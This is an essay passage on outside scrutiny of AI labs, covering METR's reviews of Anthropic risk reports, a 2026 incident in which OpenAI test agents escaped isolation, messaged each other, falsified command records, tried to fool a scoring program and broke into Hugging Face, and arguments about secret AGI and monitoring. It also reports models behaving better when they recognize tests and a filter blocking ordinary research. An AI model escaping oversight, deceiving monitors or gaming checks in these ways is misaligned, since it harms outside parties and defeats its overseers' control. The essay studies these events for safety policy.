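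OpenAI gained an easy repair and a possible warning sign to watch for in training. It owned the retraining interface, the model and far more computing power than Betley's group, but there is no public evidence that its staff had run the experiment first. The discovery probably did not depend on OpenAI offering retraining, since the effect also appeared in Qwen. Without the interface, though, OpenAI would most likely have learned of the problem a little later and from a weaker example.

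### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

As part of its openness, Anthropic has let METR check its arguments that its models are safe, which has brought it a different kind of embarrassment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access to models and free use of them from developers.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR (2025) read unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was low, but its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not have revealed. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR and with a review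 by an internal team, and it listed improvements in an appendix. It published the report without settling every disagreement because it thought the matter was timely.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It drew partly on its own measurements and on other outsiders' tests of the released model. It also suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognize Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, so similar faults might remain undiscovered.

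METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use therefore served as a large but crude outside test. A developer that uses a model only internally lacks that evidence, even if it invites many experts to examine the model.

METR's third review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research in a dangerous way. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer the survey offered was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance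 at 40 percent or at zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with each. When METR asked about these conversations, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests saying instead that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Nobody could have found this error from the published version, because the evidence was in the notes of private conversations.

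METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, based on METR's own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic learned that it had miscounted an answer and designed a poor survey, not that its model was dangerous. The correction mattered less for the model's safety record than for the company's method, because Anthropic had intended the survey as a main basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

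Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

METR had more freedom in a broader project in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the joint report, although METR said that the pilot was not designed to hold them firmly to account. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR published this on 19 May, seven weeks before agents at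 OpenAI did something of roughly that kind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps, was meant to work alone and offline, but many found a way to message each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The company linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

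OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt was working for METR under contract. On 26 August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its own account the same day.

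The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts that more or less overlapped, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether anything important was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

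About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials, and the investigators saw no large deception, though they could not exclude it. The falsified records matter for any developer that relies on transcripts to supervise its agents. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour (cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and adopting other agents' goals) but does not include falsified records.

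The two accounts also explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI described agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online as a main cause. The outsiders thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They thought many agents already had the right answer but expected the program to reject it because they had not obtained it in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's summary describes this reasoning too, so the accounts differ in emphasis. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the scoring program.

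It is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from the outside examiners. The company wrote that their assessment had informed its own analysis, but did not say which parts. The examiners had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't mark the parts that drew on their work.

### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These limits excluded the agents' first use of message boards in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's network, which lasted until 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned remedies. METR had recently argued that a full investigation should examine whether particular training had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder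 reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The investigators could not use the internal model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI had by then also stopped its own researchers from using. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

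Two other weaknesses came from the outside investigators' own position. They wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgements during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had far too much text to read, so they analysed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and uncritically taking a misbehaving agent's side, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

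### The staff who saw it first

OpenAI's own staff saw signs of the problem long before any outsider did. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led to repairs, but the leaders handling it did not understand what the agents' communication meant, and testing resumed two days later.

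This is close to what happened with the RBMK reactor. People inside the organization had the knowledge, but those who could have acted on it either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. There is no evidence that secrecy rules held it back. An outside reviewer who saw the June alert might have insisted on a halt, but that is a guess, and the outsiders who came in July could not examine OpenAI's detection and response.

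OpenAI's changes after the attack mostly used tools it already had. It had software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour but had not run it on these tests. When OpenAI tried the software afterwards, it found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its tests and paused some training. None of these changes can be clearly traced to METR or Redwood.

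Anthropic's staff also found some faults before METR did. While METR was reviewing the sabotage report, Anthropic disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks, and said the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

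### Government testers

The best evidence that outsiders caused specific repairs comes from government testing, although the developers wrote most of the public accounts. Starting in May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons and similar misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of models with some restrictions removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately.

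The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, improved how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its misuse filters, and UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without this special access. Other testers inside and outside the company spent more than 5,000 hours on the same safeguards. OpenAI does not say how many of UK AISI's findings its staff already knew about.

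The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and then tested the released version. In July 2025 it found two new security holes that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and said that the work had required an unusual combination of expertise in conventional hacking and AI.

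Testing a model before release is less useful if the results are published only afterward. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, attacked software suppliers without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September. It may well have heard the result earlier, but customers and other researchers had to wait.

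Outside testing can also do harm, so a developer that lends a dangerous model to testers has to trust their precautions as well as its own. In another UK AISI exercise, agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but the testers had given them live internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. The agents took unsanctioned action in 19 of 122 attempts, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and Willison noted that most of the others involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. He found the behaviour entirely unsurprising given how UK AISI had set up the test, while UK AISI described it as "possible, sustained, and new". On 1 October, UK AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations.

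AI companies can also reduce the access they give outside testers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it had given both governments' testers its systems at various stages of development. A year later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 and limited access to selected American organizations. UK AISI was to receive the model later, so any faults it found could be corrected only after launch.

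### AI agents as inspectors

Developers may rely less on outsiders as their own AI systems get better at safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents mitigated ten alignment failures, and compared their work with that of 28 human researchers. If agents can do this routinely, a developer will be able to fix more of its known faults without outside help.

But a researcher has to know about a failure before asking an agent to mitigate it, and Betley's group found one that apparently nobody had thought to look for. Agents might learn to search for unknown failures too, and could do it far more cheaply than people can. But a developer's agents come from the same training as the models they inspect and may share their faults. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates this risk. When one agent in the Hugging Face attack submitted malicious code under an innocent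 description, the Sol agent summarizing the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

### Mathematics from a model nobody else can use

Mathematicians can sometimes check a closed model's work without access to the model. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it has not released. The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the results include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

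Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so readers of those proofs don't have to trust OpenAI or its model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims, but that takes much less work than checking the whole argument. The other manuscripts need that full check, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors.

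By 7 October outside mathematicians had had only a day to examine the results, so nobody knows how many of those without Lean proofs will hold up. While OpenAI kept the results secret, others could not correct them or build on them, and the company's own researchers lacked expert readers for any result they wanted to use. If the delay lasted only weeks, the harm was probably small, and there is no evidence that the delay hurt OpenAI. A long delay would be worse, because a mistake in one result can spread to everything the same model derives from it.

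### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of two closed labs promised to let evaluators from independent organizations work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that developers accept these embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

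On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce the accord. An auditor who visits periodically would see less than an evaluator who works in the building, but no embedded evaluator seems to have published any findings yet.

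The value of the pledges will depend on terms that neither one settles. In the Hugging Face case, METR's six days at OpenAI came closest to embedding, and its investigators saw much more than any customer. But OpenAI chose the dates and, at first, the transcripts, and the agreed terms ruled out questions about its safeguards. An embedded evaluator who could read the alerts of late May and June as they came in and raise them with the board would have had a chance to prevent the attack instead of investigating it afterward.

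### Findings that stay private

Nobody can say how often outsiders find something that staff missed, because only published cases can be counted. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its research survey, and METR gave the companies in its joint study private reports as well as the public one. OpenAI chose which of UK AISI's discoveries to describe. The published record understates what outsiders contribute if companies tend to suppress embarrassing findings, but it makes outside testing look more effective than it usually is if they prefer to publicize problems they fixed in a day.

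The evidence on the other side has the same problem, because staff presumably find and fix most faults without telling anyone. OpenAI described its staff's early warnings only because the warnings had failed to prevent a public disaster. An evaluator embedded in a lab could collect the missing figures by recording who found each fault first, whether any staff already knew about it, and how long the repair took. The lab could publish the totals without revealing how any fault worked.

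## The argument against hiding a speedup in AI research, and the replies

Outsiders could examine the closed models of 2025 and 2026 because developers had released them or invited the outsiders in. A developer can instead keep its best model for its own staff and say little about it. It has a strong motive to do so when the model speeds up AI research, because it can then build its next model sooner, and that model may speed up its research again.

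Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a lab hiding such a speedup would probably fail to notice that its own AI had gone wrong. Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group, is a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign away his right to criticize the company.

### From a hidden model to a missed fault

Kokotajlo writes about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a system at least as good as the best human specialist at every mental task. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before the end of the decade. He guessed that companies already had new capabilities three to nine months before announcing them. He expected leaders with an AGI to hide it for longer while it automated their research, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and a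 government that might stop them.

The lab would then have only a few dozen people to check whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the company to tell the president, since a president who shared the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also expected the White House to consult few outside experts, because each one might leak the secret.

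The people in charge would have to answer questions that nobody yet knows how to settle. A system that behaves well might only be pretending. A redesign might let people read the system's thinking, but it would take time and money and make the system less capable. Kokotajlo thought the people in charge would want to believe they had not been taking huge risks, and that this would affect their answers.

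He distinguished ordinary faults in an AI system, which developers can correct by trial and error, from faults that lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. He compared AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket, whose launches kept ending in explosions even though its engineers had tested laws of physics and decades of measurements. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training.

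Kokotajlo concluded that the small group would most likely end up trusting a misaligned system. He offered rough percentages for the possible outcomes, but they add up to 95 and include two categories he never defined, so they give his conclusion little support. His argument also holds only if a larger group would have found the fault. If nobody could have found it, the lab would suffer the same disaster with or without secrecy.

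He also worried that a tiny group controlling an obedient AGI could seize power over everyone else. That would harm the public but might greatly benefit the people keeping the secret. Only the missed fault would clearly harm the developer, whose research, computers and staff would be the first things a misaligned system could damage.

### What Kokotajlo would publish

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI to grab power. By 2025 he thought that the race was happening anyway and that rivals would go about as fast as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a speedup through spies. He said that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is slightly overstated, since officials told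 a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 to secure its funding. But Stalin's agents did learn far more about it than most of Congress did.

He also decided that he had been thinking about openness too simply, as a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing. His compromise would let the public know what the newest systems can do and follow the arguments about how to handle them. Scientists would be able to study the systems, and the developer would keep the weights so that terrorists could not get them. His suggestions were quite specific:

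- Once a model reached a set score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get heavily monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish and update a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems are not endangering people, and would invite comment.
- Employees could criticize the safety case in public without anybody vetting what they wrote.

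He conceded that this would let some bad actors learn things sooner. In return he expected "10x-1000x more brainpower" to go into checking the safety case, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research with the latest models. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics.

### Thirty reviewers or a thousand

Some invented numbers show what the extra people might be worth. Suppose a system has one serious fault and each person who examines it has a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. If n people work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

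1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

Thirty reviewers would find the fault 14 percent of the time, 300 would find it 78 percent of the time, and 1,000 would find it 99 percent of the time.

How much disclosure helps depends on how hard the fault is to find. If each reviewer had a 10 percent chance of finding it, 30 reviewers would find it 96 percent of the time, and adding more would help very little. If each had a one in 100,000 chance, even 1,000 reviewers would find it only about 1 percent of the time. Disclosure helps most with faults that are moderately hard to find, and nobody knows what share of serious faults those are.

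Independence is a generous assumption, because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same tests. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that nobody in the field knows how to look for the fault, and that each reviewer's chance of finding it in the remaining cases is high enough to keep the average at 0.5 percent. Thirty reviewers then find the fault 13 percent of the time, about as often as before. A thousand find it only 60 percent of the time, and 10,000 do no better. Shared blind spots therefore reduce the large group's chance of finding the fault much more than the small group's.

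Poor access also lowers the figure. An outsider who can only query a finished product might have a tenth of an insider's chance of finding the fault. A thousand such outsiders would find it 39 percent of the time, or 48 percent with the 30 insiders added. If they all relied on the same ten public tests, they would do about as well as ten independent reviewers, who would find it 5 percent of the time.

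By the same formula, if better tools, full records and more time raised each of the original 30 reviewers' chance of finding the fault from 0.5 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them found it would be 79 percent, about the same as for 300 ordinary reviewers. A developer afraid of letting in thousands of people could get much of the benefit by giving a few dozen outsiders the tools, records and time its own staff have.

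All these figures are chances of finding a fault, not of fixing it. Engineers at Ignalina found the fault in the RBMK's control rods three years before Chernobyl, but the people who could have fixed it did not.

### Rivals close behind

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Kokotajlo had considered China but not other American companies. These companies do not spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn things from disclosure that they could not learn otherwise. Test results and accounts of how a lab uses its models would show them which direction of research works and help them raise money. Access to the models would let them train their own models on the answers those models give.

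Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that the case for a rule binding every company depends on whether companies spend less on safety when their rivals are close behind. The commenter also suspected that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, while the public, without a credible source, could dismiss it as hype.

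In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sharing science and code would do mostly good in the short and medium term. Near the end of a race to build very powerful AI, though, it could make the race too close for the leader to slow down. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and needs four more months of safety work before it can use a system responsibly. It can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it must either leave some of the work undone or let a less careful rival go first.

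Publishing capabilities without methods might not avoid the problem. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, which Kokotajlo wants published. But the model has no outside reviewers who might find a fault and no public that might demand a halt, so it includes the main drawback of his proposal and none of the benefits.

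Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already going as fast as they can. The events of 2026 do not fully support this, since OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and companies that can pause have some slack. But Bostrom's argument also assumes that a leader would use its extra time for safety, and OpenAI's data raise doubts about that. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell 59 percent in the following week, and increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The company interpreted this as a sign that compute naturally shifts to other research when new controls arrive.

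The commenters also objected that careful companies might lose the most from a rule of openness. Ideally, information would flow from reckless labs to careful ones and not back, but no rule could do that unless somebody first decided which labs were reckless.

Bostrom and Kokotajlo agree more than the argument about racing suggests. Bostrom favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and monitor its plans and goals, which is much of what Kokotajlo proposed eight years later. They disagree mainly about openness on capabilities and about whether rivals could go any faster than they already are.

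### AI systems as reviewers

A lab with an AI that can do research may not need human critics, since it could have thousands of copies look for faults. In one study, Anthropic's agents have already mitigated known alignment failures. But a thousand copies of one model are more like one reviewer working a thousand times longer than like a thousand independent reviewers. In the example above, the copies could raise the chance of finding faults the model can recognize, but they would not change the 40 percent. If a fault makes the model conceal things, its copies may conceal them too.

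AI reviewers could also make outside critics less useful by comparison, unless the critics get the same models. *Model access for third-parties* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) illustrates this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which the best internal AI multiplies a company's pace of software research by 84 in February 2029. Nardo guessed that outsiders would get a multiple of about 9 using AI models three months older, and about 3 using models six months older. Nardo expected these figures to exaggerate the gap, since outsiders would mostly work on problems where AI helps less. The 84 also comes from Kokotajlo's own group, so it isn't independent support for him.

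Nardo wrote that in late June 2026 the labs' most powerful internal models were already not for sale, and that hardly any outside AI safety groups had access to them. Nardo thought that giving these groups the labs' best models might be worth more than increasing their staff tenfold.

Some people who replied to Nardo said that safeguards meant to stop misuse of public models also kept blocking ordinary safety research. One reported that Claude Fable, Anthropic's public model, had blocked a question about whether the human brain is undertrained. But METR had said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its evaluation, so a developer can solve this problem for groups it trusts.

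### The cost of bad reports

False reports from outsiders might waste the time of the few people who can fix anything. If each of the 1,000 reviewers in the earlier example also had a 5 percent chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, staff would receive about 50 false reports and five true ones. If staff had time to check only a third of the reports, chosen at random, each reviewer's chance of getting the real fault noticed would fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.17 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeded would still be 81 percent.

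Noise is therefore a smaller problem than shared blind spots if staff choose fairly among the reports, but they may not. An office as dismissive of complaints as the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance could receive five correct reports and believe none of them. A lab could reduce the noise by admitting only qualified reviewers, which Kokotajlo's monitored access would allow.

### How much faster the labs say they are

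His prediction that leaders would hide their speedups has so far been half right. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because the remaining work may limit the overall pace. If AI did a quarter of a project instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the project would finish only a third faster. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 did address speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the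 central estimate just under two and said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The wording mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a level that calls for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of the previous report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large speedup before AI could fully automate research.

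METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside check on any lab's speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. They also saw data on computing power and staffing, and test scores for unreleased models.

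Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look steeper.

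Most of the METR team concluded from this, and from evidence the team could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

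Anthropic's employees rated their tools much more highly. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for the result, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

### What outsiders had missed

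An observer who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models the company had not launched.

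Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. He also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even people who study the subject full time had guessed too low. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because lab employees had been saying for months that work was moving fast. The secrecy therefore worked best on people who wanted data before they would believe those employees.

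The three unreleased models are also relevant to Kokotajlo's guess about delay. The first was still unreleased when METR published on 5 November, at least three months after its training ended. Three months is at the short end of his range, and a model can help with research throughout that time. If research moves at twice the old pace, a three-month delay hides as much progress as used to take six months.

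### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more about how its staff use AI than about how much faster its research is going. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more, according to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

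The update also reports that in October agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind the Astra models. OpenAI warned that employees may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, so the success rates may not measure the same work throughout.

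The closest thing to a speedup figure in that report is an index, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's measure, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The ratio is about 1.2, well below METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, but the two sets of figures cover different periods and models, so we can't conclude from them that Anthropic is accelerating more.

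Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked these numbers as METR checked Anthropic's. OpenAI chose the measures, classified the tasks with its own AI and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It did publish some unflattering figures, such as the shift of compute away from Astra and the share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that had needed human help, which was over half. It also says the law should require every lab to track and report such indicators, which would remove the disadvantage of disclosing alone.

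### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what was driving the speedup was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still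 weighing this tradeoff.

The company is making the same objection as the forum commenter, and it stands to profit from it. The objection could still be right, because a rival that learned which kinds of research AI speeds up most could copy the arrangement in weeks. Outsiders cannot judge whether the removed passages would have revealed this, much as the Supreme Court could not judge what the Air Force's stealth programmes would have taught the builders of the A-12.

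Anthropic may also be losing something by withholding the data. Its staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Economists and statisticians who study productivity might help settle the question, but Anthropic has removed the data they would need. It could show the data to a few of them under a confidentiality agreement without giving rivals anything.

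The assessment also falls well short of what Kokotajlo asked for. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received use of the unreleased models. It measured how fast they had improved but did not examine them for faults, so its eleven weeks at Anthropic did little to increase the number of people looking for misalignment in the systems that matter most to Kokotajlo's argument.

### What disclosure cost the labs

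No rival is known to have sped up because of anything Anthropic or OpenAI published in these reports. Outsiders seem to have learned at most a date from them. Willison noticed a steep rise from late July in OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher, and guessed that this was when employees got the model later released as Astra. Rivals could have made the same guess, but it would have been of little use in September, when the model was already on its way to customers.

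The gains are also hard to see in the record. METR's figure reached the public when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast, but regulators may not. A company in that position benefits both from an outside estimate that people believe and from hiding the details. Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if disclosure were likely to bring a shutdown, the case Kokotajlo had in mind.

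Disclosure seems to have encouraged more disclosure. OpenAI said in November that it was heartened to see other organizations publishing measurements, and McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. If each lab publishes partly because the others do, publishing puts each at less of a disadvantage, but any of them could stop.

### How far the older cases apply

Britain hid the existence of Colossus. The two labs have disclosed that a speedup exists and roughly how large it is, but they withhold its causes and their newest models. Rivals therefore know that a speedup is possible, as physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, while outsiders know too little to check the work.

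In the better-documented cases, a few well-informed people would usually have been enough to find the faults, as Segrè and Feynman were at Oak Ridge. These cases don't show a need for 10,000 reviewers, but they support the less ambitious half of Kokotajlo's proposal, which is to give competent outsiders real access and require someone to answer them. The natural experiments with patents are better evidence that having many readers helps, because they show strangers building on work when they can read it. However, those strangers were inventors with something to sell, and they were not looking for faults.

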